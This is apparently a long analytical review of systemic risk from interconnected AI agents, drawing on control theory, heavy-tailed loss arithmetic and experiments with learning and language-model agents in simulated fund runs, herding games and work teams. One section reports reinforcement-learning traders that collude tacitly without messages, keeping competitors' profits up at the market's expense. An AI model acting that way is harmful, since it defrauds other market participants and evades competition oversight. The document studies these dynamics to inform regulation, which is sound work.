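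Reaching a state is also easier than staying there. Cowan and colleagues note that holding several quantities at chosen values takes at least as many independent inputs as there are quantities. A manufacturer that can change only its price could hold total orders steady, but it couldn't also hold each wholesaler's stock at a separate target.

The controller must also know the system. Checking Kalman's condition directly requires every entry of A and B, and *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) points out that these are often unknown. Liu and colleagues found a way to determine whether control is possible without exact connection strengths, but calculating the right input still requires them and a good estimate of the current state. For AI agents, these entries may also change each time a developer updates a model.

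The equation is linear, so doubling an input doubles its effect, but systems that collapse suddenly are nonlinear. Jiang and Lai (2019), in *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, tested how much this difference matters with models of 43 real networks of plants and their pollinators. They started each model in a state of mass extinction, held one pollinator species at a healthy level, and gradually improved conditions until the whole network recovered. Well-connected species were usually the most useful for recovery. Linear theory ranked poorly connected species higher, and in most of the networks the two rankings ran in opposite directions. In part of a yeast gene network, some genes had a greater than 80% chance of being among the necessary inputs according to linear theory, but controlling any of them did nothing to restore the network.

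Jiang and Lai add that no general theory of control exists for nonlinear networks, so no such theory can show whether AI-mediated systems are controllable. Their ecological models suggest that the strict definition of control is too demanding. Holding one well-chosen species steady could help to restore a collapsed network, and this did not require the power to set every species to any possible level. Likewise, a regulator who wants to prevent a run on infant formula needs to keep orders within a range but does not need to decide each wholesaler's purchases.

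Helbing therefore disagrees with Liu and colleagues less than it seems. Kalman's condition covers only the routes by which a controller can reach each unit. A dense network can offer many such routes and still amplify small disturbances faster than the controller can measure and correct them.

### Heavy tails and the limits of data

Helbing makes a separate argument about both forecasting and control. It involves two systems, where the output of the first is the input of the second. The fluctuations of each component in the first system follow a bell curve. If the components are strongly connected, Helbing argues, cascades can still give the output a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large events are common enough to dominate the average or the variance. Some of these distributions have no defined variance, and the most extreme have no defined mean either. The second system could then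 receive an input of any size. Helbing therefore holds that even complete data would not make some outcomes predictable or controllable.

The first step describes a real possibility. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) explain it using the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many independent fluctuations tends towards a bell curve. The theorem no longer applies when fluctuations reinforce one another. Taleb and colleagues contrast body weight, where no adult weighs as much as ten average ones, with wealth, where one person can own more than the poorest two billion people.

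The second step can be tested with an example from Helbing's most extreme class. Let the chance that a loss exceeds *x* be *x*<sup>−0.5</sup>, for *x* from 1 upward. Half of all losses are then below 4, but one in a hundred exceeds 10,000. The mean is infinite. No real system can lose more than it contains, however, so suppose that *L* is the largest possible loss and count anything above it as *L*. The mean is then

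1 + ∫₁<sup>L</sup> *x*<sup>−0.5</sup> d*x* = 2√*L* − 1.

| Largest possible loss (*L*) | Mean loss | Share of events that reach *L* | Their share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 | 10% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 199 | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,999 | 0.1% | 50% |

The mean loss is finite in every row, so "undefined" describes an idealised infinite system. But the mean depends on the system's size, growing about tenfold when the system grows a hundredfold, while the typical loss stays at 4.

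Prediction and control could both still be possible if the mean were undefined. The formula gives the exact probability of a loss above any chosen size. If the second system caps its input at 100, its average input is 19, however large the first system's shocks become. A controller that absorbs shocks instead of capping them is worse off, because no fixed reserve is always enough. In the example, a reserve of 10,000 fails once in a hundred events, and halving that rate takes a reserve four times as large.

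Helbing's argument is much stronger as a warning about learning from experience. If a system has *L* at 1,000,000, and an analyst who doesn't know the formula has records of 100 events, there is a 37% chance that the records contain no losses above 10,000, even though such losses cause 95% of the average damage. In that case the analyst would enormously underestimate the danger without having made any mistake. Taleb and colleagues describe something like this in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when two decades of stable data, which economists called the Great Moderation, misled people who relied on historical statistics.

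How far this applies to AI is unknown. Helbing shows that strong connections may produce such distributions, but he gives no measurement showing that any network of AI systems belongs in the extreme class. Such a measurement would require records of many failures, including large ones.

### Date, probability and conditions

Forecasting a failure can mean predicting its date, its probability or the conditions that make it likely. In the infant formula case, nobody could have predicted the day of the storm months ahead. But an insurer could have estimated from shipping records how often storms close the port, and an engineer who had read the instructions of all five systems could have predicted that any closure would start a run, without knowing anything about the weather.

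Heavy tails and short records mainly make the second kind of forecast less reliable. Taleb and colleagues argue that the third kind can still be possible, because an analyst can tell that a risk is systemic by examining the connections along which harm would spread, even without knowing what the harm will be. They used this argument to call for severe limits on genetically modified crops, but it doesn't establish how likely a failure is. A list of dangerous conditions can also be too long to be useful. Still, knowing the conditions is often enough to act on, since a cap on orders works whatever event triggers the failure.

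The conditions may also be detectable in data. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Marten Scheffer and colleagues, 2009) describes critical slowing down, in which a system recovers from small disturbances more slowly as it approaches a tipping point. Many systems behave this way. At the tipping point, a slight further change causes an abrupt shift, as when a clear lake turns murky.

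In a simple model, a fraction *r* of any deviation from normal remains after each step, while random disturbances keep adding new deviations. As the tipping point approaches, *r* approaches 1. A deviation halves in one step when *r* is 0.5, in between six and seven steps when it is 0.9, and in 69 steps when it is 0.99. Deviations therefore accumulate, and across these three values the variance rises from 1.3 times that of the disturbances to 5.3 times and then to 50 times. Each measurement also resembles the one before it more closely. The method is attractive because an observer can look for both changes without knowing why the system is losing stability.

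In 2012 the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings raised two main objections to early warning signals of tipping points. The first was that researchers had often tested the signals on historical collapses. They called this a form of the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance of the evidence given guilt with the chance of guilt given the evidence. They simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point and selected the runs that had collapsed by chance. The standard statistics wrongly indicated an approaching tipping point in these runs unusually often. A high success rate among past collapses is therefore weak evidence of how the signals would perform on a system whose outcome is still unknown. The second objection was that users of the method rarely reported its error rates. When Boettiger and Hastings estimated these rates, common indicators often missed real transitions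 or raised false alarms, even under favourable assumptions. How much harm false alarms do also depends on how rare real failures are, which matters for any institution that issues warnings.

Their criticism limits what an observer can conclude from a rising variance, but it doesn't refute critical slowing down, which follows from the mathematics of many tipping points. The method may suit AI systems in one respect, because automated markets produce far more data than lakes do. But when a faulty update reaches every user of a model at once, the system may not have been recovering more slowly beforehand, which would leave nothing to detect. The method is more useful for cascades that build up gradually, such as those in a market where each disruption to orders takes longer to fade than the last.

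### Why one actor may be unable to do it

None of these mathematical results is specifically about a single actor. The case that no single actor can control or forecast a system comes mostly from economics and law, and it has three parts.

Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. Suppose each wholesaler could prevent its agent from ordering extra during a disruption, but would lose 10 in sales by doing so. Each such limit would save every wholesaler 5 in expected losses and save pharmacies and parents 20. A wholesaler acting alone would pay 10 to gain 5, so it leaves its agent as it is. If all four acted, each would pay 10 and gain 20. Every firm understands the danger and could reduce it, but none has enough reason to do so alone.

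Each actor also knows only part of the system. A bank knows who it has lent to, but it may not know who else its borrowers owe money to. A wholesaler knows which AI model it uses, but it may not know whether its rivals use the same one. When Queen Elizabeth II asked why nobody had foreseen the financial crisis, the British Academy replied, in a passage Helbing quotes, that everyone seemed to be doing their own job properly but that people had failed to see how this "added up to a series of interconnected imbalances". More data from each bank about itself would not have revealed those imbalances.

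Authority is also divided. No wholesaler can switch off another's agent, and a regulator may have power over medicines but not over software. In Kalman's equation, each actor has its own small input matrix B, meaning that it can directly affect only a small part of the system.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale AI risks by accountability. Its first type, "diffusion of responsibility", covers risks from technology that no unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating. The other five types assume that such a group exists, and differ in what it expected or intended. The paper gives the American "flash crash" of 2010 as a real example of the first type. In that crash, trading algorithms from many companies briefly wiped more than $1 trillion off share prices.

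The paper illustrates this type of risk with two fictional stories. In one, employers use a free algorithm to predict whether applicants will be arrested. People who resemble past offenders can't find work, some of them steal, and police who use the same algorithm arrest more of the unemployed, which confirms its predictions. In the other, companies automate their management to keep up with competitors. The fastest companies prefer to trade with one another and eventually form a "production web" that supplies all its own needs. Auditors can no longer follow what it does, people come to depend on its products, and it gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

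These stories describe mechanisms but provide no evidence of how likely those mechanisms are. They also leave more room for control than they first appear to. In the first, courts and regulators try to ban the algorithm and fail because it uses only public information, an obstacle that a legislature could remove. In the second, people face what Critch and Russell call a collective action problem in deciding when and how to shut the web down. In their best case, people succeed but endure decades of hardship. In the flash crash, people intervened and reversed the damage.

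Somebody may be able to prevent a harm even if nobody is responsible for it. Writers on AI easily confuse a lack of responsibility with a lack of control, and either one with a lack of intent. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for instance, defines systemic risks partly as threats that "no single actor intended" and adds that responsibility is spread too widely for traditional accountability. A lack of responsibility does weaken control indirectly, because a firm that expects no blame has less reason to take precautions. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that AI agents could fill the economy with activity for which no entity is responsible. This is a problem of law and incentives, and assigning liability could reduce it without making any system more predictable.

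Policymakers usually divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Drawing on international politics, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division directs attention to the last step before a harm, when a person misuses a system or the system malfunctions. They added *structural* risks, which arise from how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, and from how that situation shapes the technology. For example, if AI made it easier to locate a rival's nuclear missiles, each side might fear losing its missiles in a first strike and feel pressure to launch early, even if nobody misused the technology and it worked perfectly.

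The idea of structural risk usefully shifts attention from the last decision to the pressures behind it. It is less useful for sorting risks, because almost every accident has structural causes too. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concedes that a category for risks where such causes are especially important would have vague boundaries. A structural cause also doesn't make an outcome impossible to forecast. Zwetsloot and Dafoe could describe the danger to nuclear deterrence in advance because the incentives were visible.

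Whether a single actor can control a system also depends on how power is distributed. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) examines how several harms from AI could combine into a catastrophe, and assumes without argument that no single actor will come to dominate the world in the coming decades. If a government or company did, it might gain the authority that others lack, although it would still face unknown dynamics and heavy tails. Few people would regard such dominance as a solution, and Bales lists extreme concentration of power among the outcomes that deserve serious worry.

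### What several actors could do together

Several actors can often control a system that one actor can't. In the chain of twenty units, a single controller at the first unit needed a push of 524,288 to move the last by 1. If four actors control the first, sixth, eleventh and sixteenth units, no unit is more than four steps from a controller, and a push of 16 is enough. With a controller every five units, the same push is enough for a chain of any length. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that certain networks can be controlled with constant energy, whatever their size, if a fixed fraction of the units are controlled. Their method divides the network into clusters and designs a control law for each, so it doesn't require a central authority to manage every unit.

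More participants also help with observation. *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks* (Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues, 2015) shows that the uncertainty caused by noisy measurements depends strongly on the number of units that people observe directly, just as the energy needed for control depends strongly on the number they drive directly. If the four wholesalers and the manufacturer pooled their agents' instructions, they would have the information the engineer needed to predict the run, and together they would control every switch.

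The main difficulty is getting such a coalition to form and hold. If three of the wholesalers limit their agents, each of them pays 10 and gains 15, while the fourth gains 15 and pays nothing. The fourth therefore has no reason to join, and the others may leave when they notice. An agreement among rivals to restrict their purchases may also be illegal under competition law, whatever its purpose. A public authority can overcome both obstacles by imposing the limit on everyone. Critch and Russell give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which tests and classifies products whose harm no individual consumer could detect, such as food containing small amounts of lead. They also note that the oil industry, though built by people, has proved very hard to regulate because companies interfere with the regulators.

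A coalition also has to act in time. The run on infant formula takes an hour, which is less time than five companies would need to arrange a meeting. They would have to agree on the limits beforehand and let software apply them, so they would have to decide what counts as a dangerous level of orders before they had seen a run. Pooled records help with that decision only to the extent that the future resembles the past, and they won't include the worst events if no member has recorded them.

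## Experiments with AI agents that trade, decide and communicate

Researchers need experiments to learn what AI agents do when each one's best choice depends on what the others choose, because theory can only show how a group of sound parts might fail. Since 2025, they have placed agents in simulated markets, naming games and work teams. Some groups acted in unison, some split, and some made fewer mistakes than their members did alone. The outcome depended mostly on how the agents reached decisions and what information each one had.

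### A run on a simulated fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *Ex Machina*, simulated a mutual fund that investors can leave early. The four economists work at the Deutsche Bundesbank, Stanford University, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the University of Naples Federico II. Their fund has 50 investors with one share each. Thirty of them are AI agents that either redeem their share now or stay, and the other 20 always stay. An investor who redeems receives 1. To pay out that 1, the fund must sell assets worth 1.25, because it has to sell at a discount, and the investors who stay bear the cost. If *W* investors redeem, each one who stays receives

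2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*),

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments.

If nobody else redeems, staying pays 2θ, so staying is better than redeeming if θ is above 0.5. If the other 29 agents all redeem, the fund has 13.75 in assets left for 21 shares. Staying then pays about 1.31θ, so it is better only if θ is above about 0.76. Between those two values, an agent should do whatever it expects the others to do, and economic theory predicts that either everyone redeems or everyone stays. Any redemption when θ is above 0.5 is wasteful, because the investors would all earn more if everyone stayed.

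Anand and colleagues ran this game with two kinds of agent. The first kind uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial, error and reward. Each agent estimates the payoff of each action and normally chooses the action with the higher estimate. After every round, it replaces the estimate for the action it took with nine-tenths of the old estimate plus one-tenth of the payoff it received. It also sometimes acts at random to keep testing both actions. The share of random actions falls to about 37% after 100,000 rounds and to under 1% by the end of training at 500,000.

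The second kind of agent was a large language model, DeepSeek's R1, which was given a description of the game and output its reasoning, then "redeem" or "stay". Each investor was a separate request to the same model, with identical text and randomness set to zero. These agents played once and did not learn from the result.

An agent of either kind playing alone switched from redeeming to staying at a θ of about 0.5, as it should. Groups of thirty also behaved correctly when θ was very low or very high. In between, the Q-learning agents all switched at 0.558, the point at which an investor would be indifferent between redeeming and staying if each of the other agents tossed a coin. In that range, some of the language models redeemed while others stayed.

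### Why the learning agents ran together

Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default, so that the fund paid its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average return was the same as before, so theory predicted no change. The language models behaved almost exactly as they had. The Q-learning agents redeemed together until θ reached about 0.85, although staying in the fund paid more on average once θ was above 0.76, whatever the others did.

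The cause is a known bias in learning called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. For example, when θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, staying pays 2 in 80% of rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 1.6. Each default cuts an agent's estimate for staying by a tenth, so five in a row lower it from 1.6 to 0.94. Redeeming always pays 1, so the agent switches to redeeming. The chance of five defaults in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but training is long enough for such rare sequences to occur.

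An agent that redeems learns more about staying only from its random trials. For an agent without rivals, one successful trial would pay 2 and raise its estimate to 1.05, enough for it to start staying again. But in a group, a default hits every agent that stayed, so many may switch to redeeming at about the same time. If the other 29 are redeeming, a successful trial pays only 1.31 and raises the estimate to 0.98. The agent would then need at least two successes to return to staying, and the trials become rarer over time.

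The arithmetic suggests that this run is only partly a case of a system failing although each part works. The bias is a flaw in every agent, and a test of one agent under default risk might have revealed it. *Ex Machina* reports its single-agent test only for the game without default. Being in a group makes the mistake hard for the agents to unlearn. The failure is therefore in large part common-mode, because thirty copies of one learning rule react to the same defaults. In slides for a December 2025 presentation, Anand and colleagues called the excessive redemptions "a rational adaptation" rather than a bug. That description is generous, because the agents keep choosing the action with the lower average payoff.

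Anand and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. When the fund paid 0.75 instead of nothing in a default, with the average return unchanged, the agents began to stay at a θ about 0.2 lower. Slower learning only postponed the run. In another version, investors who redeemed late could find the fund empty. The run got worse even though redeeming was now riskier, and the agents kept redeeming until θ was about 0.95. This happened because a mass withdrawal now left those who stayed with nothing for certain, while those who redeemed still had a chance of being early enough.

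### Why the language models disagreed

The language models made almost no mistakes in arithmetic. At a θ of 0.6, for example, staying pays more as long as fewer than 20 other investors redeem, and the models calculated that number correctly in their written reasoning. The models differed in what they assumed about the other investors. Anand and colleagues call these assumptions beliefs and used another language model to sort them. Some models assumed that the others would settle on the outcome that was best for everyone, and they stayed. The rest redeemed. They assumed that the others would play safe, assumed that the others were equally likely to stay or redeem, or considered only the worst case.

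The instructions gave no reason to prefer one assumption over another. Anand and colleagues think that tiny numerical differences between separate requests were enough to make identical models reason differently. Thirty copies of one model, given the same information, did not all do the same thing, which matters for the argument about monoculture.

The resulting withdrawals were partial and did less damage than a full run. If 15 agents redeem when θ is 0.6, those who stay receive 1.07 instead of the 1.20 they would have received had everyone stayed. Anand and colleagues regard such outcomes as less predictable, but that may be partly because the group was small. If 30 agents each redeem independently with a probability of one-half, the share that redeems typically varies by about 9 percentage points from one run to the next, compared with about 1 point for 3,000 agents. Independent disagreements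 average out in a large population, which makes the total easier to forecast. The study's three runs are too few to estimate the size of the variation reliably.

A common influence would not average out in this way. Anand and colleagues found one such influence in the wording of the instructions. When they removed every mention of funds and money but kept the payoffs the same, fewer agents redeemed. They suspect that financial language brings out a caution that models acquire in training. If so, a change of wording in a popular investment app could shift many investors in the same direction.

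The agents behaved differently in another version, where none of them knew θ and each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of it. All thirty language models now reasoned that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some cutoff, and they used a cutoff themselves. In the round that the study describes in detail, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, because their estimates differed even though they shared a rule. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), which summarises the work, instead reports that such signals lead language models to take the same action. The shared rule still lets a forecaster who knows θ and the size of the errors in the estimates work out roughly what share will redeem.

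Inaccurate estimates made the Q-learning agents redeem more often than theory predicts, even without default risk. But the same change that gave the language models a common rule stopped the Q-learning agents from all acting together, and partial withdrawals continued until the end of training.

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), a later study, suggests that such failures also occur with models other than DeepSeek's. It found failures across seven language models, which it tested in bank runs, crowdfunding and debt rollover, where lenders decide whether to renew a loan. The study also tested three remedies, which changed the agents' commitments, information or incentives. The same remedy could help one model much more than another, and it succeeded if it secured enough commitments before the failure became self-reinforcing. A regulator therefore could not assume that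 a measure tested on one model would still work after investors moved to another.

### Language models that ignore the crowd

Some evidence goes against the expectation that AI will make markets move in step. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people.

Herding can be a problem even among careful traders, as a standard example shows. Each trader receives a private hint about whether an asset is worth buying, and the hint is right 70% of the time. The traders decide one after another and can see what earlier traders did. If the first two buy, a third whose hint points to selling has two hints against one, and so buys as well. Every later trader is in the same position, so the information in their hints is lost. If the first two hints were wrong, which happens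 9% of the time, every later trader buys a bad asset despite reasoning correctly. In a real market, the price would rise with each purchase, which makes such a chain less likely.

The language models relied mostly on their private information and gave less weight to market trends. Hansen and Lee judged the models' decisions more rational than people's and concluded that wider use of AI for investment advice might lead to fewer price bubbles. This fits the finding in *Ex Machina* that private signals give language models a steady basis for decisions.

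Hansen and Lee found an important exception when they explicitly guided the models to make profit-maximising decisions. The models could then be induced to herd where herding was the best strategy. Firms that trade for profit are likely to give their agents similar instructions, so the exception may be closer to real use than the main result. Hansen and Lee think such herding can improve market discipline but still has implications for financial stability. The models had also inherited some human biases. At a workshop in November 2025, Haoyang Liu, a discussant of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, pointed out that AI could either increase or reduce herding, and could do the same to instability.

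Information may be less private in practice than in an experiment, where the experimenter can give each agent a separate hint. Firms that use one model to interpret the same news could all make the same trades, like the wholesalers who shared a forecasting model.

### Collusion without messages

Learning agents can also coordinate in ways that benefit them. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which informed speculators trade through reinforcement learning. The speculators earned more than they would have under competition, although they did not communicate and had no agreement or intention to collude. This made the market less competitive and less efficient.

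Dou and colleagues identify two mechanisms, the first of which depends on retaliation. Suppose that two speculators each earn 10 per round while both trade cautiously. One could earn 14 by trading aggressively, but the other would see the price move and trade aggressively too. Both might then earn 4 for several rounds. Compared with staying cautious, the aggressive trader gains 4 once and loses 6 in each round of retaliation, so caution is more profitable. The speculators need no information beyond the price to sustain this arrangement. The second mechanism resembles the hot stove effect. Algorithms of the same design undervalue aggressive trading after some bad results and stop trying it, so they all trade cautiously without any threat of retaliation.

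The ECB summary contrasts this "win-win" coordination with the "lose-lose" run on the fund. Every investor would gain if someone stopped a run, so an authority that imposed a limit could expect some support. The owners of colluding algorithms, however, profit from the collusion and have no reason to end it. Their records contain no messages for an investigator to find, so a competition authority would have to infer the collusion from prices and profits, or test the algorithms against one another.

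### Conventions that nobody chose

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired language-model agents at random, in populations of 24 to 200, and asked each agent in a pair to choose a name from a list. The two earned a reward only if they chose the same name. Otherwise they lost points and saw each other's choice. Each agent could consult only a short record of its own recent encounters and didn't know that it belonged to a population.

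Populations nevertheless settled on a single name. They could also favour particular names even if the same models showed no preference when tested individually. This is a clear case of emergent behaviour, and it supports the warning that tests of single agents can miss what a group will do. Running the group several times would have revealed the preference.

The researchers also introduced a minority of agents that always used a different name. Once the minority was large enough, the whole population adopted its name, though the size required varied by model. This partly undercuts the claim that nobody can steer such a system, because a small group without formal authority changed everyone's behaviour. A regulator or an attacker could do the same. But the game made this easy, because the agents had no reason to care which name they used. Traders who would lose money by switching might be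 much harder to influence.

### How a team's structure affects its errors

Unlike investors and speculators, who have separate interests, agents in a work team share a task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents browsed the web, analysed companies, planned constructions in the game Minecraft, did office tasks, repaired software and ran command-line jobs. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task and structure, and gave teams and single agents the same computing budget.

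In an "independent" team, agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a "centralised" team, a coordinator assigns the work and checks it. In a "decentralised" team, agents discuss the task with one another. A "hybrid" team has both a coordinator and some discussion between agents. The third column below is calculated from the second.

| Structure | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to a single agent | "Error amplification" in the records of the work |
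|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues estimated the figure of 17.2 from the text that agents produced while working, as a measure of the extra work caused by failures of coordination. It does not mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often; the researchers put the increase in failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times, and their average success rates imply an even smaller increase for three of the four structures. The amplification figure also did not significantly predict success once they had allowed for other measures, such as how efficiently the team worked. Although they write of mistakes that cascade, the members of an independent team pass nothing to one another. Their mistakes reach the final answer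 because no agent checks for them.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models how checking affects the failure rate of a team of *n* agents. Each agent does one part of a task and makes an error with probability *p*, and the task fails if any error survives. With four agents and a *p* of 10%, an unchecked team fails 34% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>), or 3.4 times as often as one agent doing one part. If a coordinator catches three-quarters of the errors, the team fails 9.6% of the time, slightly less often than one agent alone. Without checking, a team can fail at most *n* times as often as one agent. The paper sets its theorem beside the figures of 17.2 and 4.4, but the largest teams that Kim and colleagues tested had nine agents, so 17.2 cannot be a ratio of this kind.

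Checking reduced mistakes. In teams with a coordinator or discussion, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% in financial analysis. In independent teams, they rose by 4.6%. Yet the teams that checked completed about as many tasks as single agents did, probably because messages used up part of a fixed computing budget and left less for the work.

The benefit depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, different agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time, and centralised teams raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. In Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time, centralised teams 28% and independent teams 17%. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory,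 which they could all already see, and spent much of its budget on messages.

A coordinator can also spread an error. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this with an equation for the early stage of an error's spread:

s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t).

Here s lists how likely each agent is to hold the error, and A records which agents are linked. β is the rate at which the error passes along a link, and δ is the rate at which agents drop it. I is the identity matrix, which leaves s unchanged. The error grows at first if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of A, which tends to be higher in densely linked groups. This is the same kind of threshold as in the cascade calculation, except that agents can now drop the error. For a coordinator with four workers ρ is 2, and for five agents that all communicate with one another it is 4. If agents drop an error at a rate of 0.3, it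 starts to spread when β exceeds 0.15 in the first group and 0.075 in the second.

Kim and colleagues found the least error amplification in centralised teams. But *From Spark to Fire* reports experiments in which errors quickly reached almost everyone in groups organised around a hub, and accumulated more slowly in decentralised ones. The two results are compatible if the effect of a coordinator depends on where the error starts. A coordinator that checks the workers can stop their mistakes before they reach the final answer. But if the coordinator's own message is wrong, all the workers receive it at once and may have no other source to check it against.

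### Which designs produced unison, division or stability

Using the same model was neither necessary nor sufficient for agents to act alike. Identical language models with identical instructions made different choices when they had no basis for predicting one another. The groups that did act alike had some other influence pushing them to do so, such as shared losses, a reward for matching or the prospect of retaliation. To tell whether firms that use the same model would act alike, an inspector would also need to know how their agents learn and what the agents gain by following the others.

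Disagreement protected the fund from a full run, but it also kept the agents from reaching the better outcome in which everyone stays. Groups were steadier than their members mainly when the decision drew on independent information, either from private signals or from someone who checked the work. In a small trial by Kim and colleagues of 13 mixed teams, combining different models did not reliably substitute for such information. Centralised mixed teams did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralised ones did 2 points better.

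The experimenters could forecast some outcomes but not others. Kim and colleagues built a statistical model that picked the best structure in 87% of the combinations held back for testing, compared with 20% for random choice. It was much worse at predicting the actual success rate on an unfamiliar kind of task. Standard economic theory failed to predict the run on the fund under default risk, but a simulation revealed it. In principle, anyone who knew the agents' learning rule and the fund's terms could have used that simulation to forecast the run. For this reason, Anand and colleagues want regulators to collect data on the types of AI that investors use and how they were trained.

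The experimenters could also change most of the outcomes by altering payoffs, information, instructions or team structure. Unlike any participant in a market, they owned every agent, set every rule and could start again after a failure. Their success shows that one actor with complete authority can often correct such a system, but not whether a fund manager or a regulator with limited authority could. The slides for *Ex Machina* raise the question of whether a "kill-switch" for AI agents would be a viable and sensible way to prevent panics, but none of the experiments tested one.

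### From closed games to open markets

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) argues that the systemic effects of AI depend less on the abilities of individual models than on how firms build agents into their procedures, infrastructure and market networks. Closed games omit most of these connections. The fund in *Ex Machina* has no lenders and no competitors, and its investors hold nothing else that they might have to sell. A run therefore ends at the fund, and the experiment can't show whether it would cause other failures.

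Real markets also mix different kinds of agent, which *Ex Machina* leaves for future research. Its payoffs suggest that the mixture could matter a great deal. Suppose that θ is 0.6, the fund can default, and the 30 agents are 21 Q-learners that redeem out of learned caution and nine language models that calculate correctly. Staying pays more only if fewer than 20 others redeem, so if the language models know what the Q-learners will do, their best choice is to redeem too. They would then complete a run that the biased Q-learners had started. With only ten Q-learners, the twenty language models could all stay and earn more by doing so. An experiment with one kind of agent can't show where a real market falls between these cases.

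A firm whose agent lost money in one run would also react. It might retrain the agent, replace the model or instruct it to leave sooner next time, and its rivals wouldn't know which. In the experiments, the learning rule and instructions stayed fixed while the agents played, so the results show how agents adapt to one another but not how firms adapt. Firms' changes could make a market safer if they withdrew agents that exit too readily, or more fragile if each firm trained its agent to leave first.

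## How far AI already ties organisations together

In the experiments, researchers put all the agents in the same market or team. The results therefore don't show whether real organisations have such links. Most measurements of those links come from finance, where supervisors regularly survey the firms they oversee. The surveys show that many firms depend on the same few providers. They contain much less about automated systems that react to one another, and almost nothing about agents that communicate.

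### How many firms use AI, and for what

Adoption figures vary widely with the kind of firm surveyed and the question asked. In 2024, 13% of non-financial companies in the European Union reported using some form of AI, up from 8% a year earlier (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, 2025). The share was above 25% in Denmark and Sweden but below 4% in Greece, Hungary, Poland, Bulgaria and Romania. Actual use may be higher, because some employees use AI tools that their employer hasn't officially adopted.

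More financial firms are using AI. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) describes a regulators' report in which adoption among Canadian financial institutions rose from roughly 30% in 2019 to 50% in 2023 and was projected to reach 70% by 2026. In the United Kingdom, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 financial firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Three-quarters already used AI, and another 10% planned to within three years.

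In a survey by the University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of respondents in the financial sector were adopting agentic AI, Inc. Russia reports. That total combines 23% that were expanding their use of agents or rebuilding processes around them with 29% that were still only running pilots. Inc. Russia does not give the number of respondents or the definition of an agent. The definition matters because a program that answers customers' questions creates far weaker links between banks than one that can move their money.

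The number of firms using AI is also a poor measure of how much they let it decide. In the UK survey, about 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Those answers are two years old and mostly predate AI agents. But in November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). The investors in *Ex Machina* made every decision without a human. Few language models in real markets seem to have that freedom yet, although older trading algorithms do.

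### Dependence on a few providers

In the UK survey, the three most common cloud providers, which rent out computing power and storage, accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named. The top three model suppliers accounted for 44%, and the top three data suppliers for 33%. Outside suppliers had built a third of the AI applications in use, compared with 17% in 2022.

These shares give a rough idea of how often two firms depend on the same company. Two cloud providers picked at random from the firms' answers would be the same company at least 18% of the time, even if the top three have equal shares, which makes the overlap smallest (0.73² ÷ 3). For models the minimum is about 6%. That figure may understate shared dependence, because two rival models can run in the same cloud company's data centres, and a bank that buys fraud-detection software may not know which model is inside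 it.

Firms can share a risk even if they use AI for unrelated purposes. Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), published by the ECB, examines this risk. It found that banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, and that sharing a technology exposes them to the same risks whatever the task, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). If a provider's service stops, one bank may be unable to approve loans and another unable to check payments, even if the two banks have no dealings with each other.

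Official bodies largely agree about this exposure. The ECB wrote in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" amplifies operational risk. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed concentration among providers as one of the main vulnerabilities from AI in a 2024 report.

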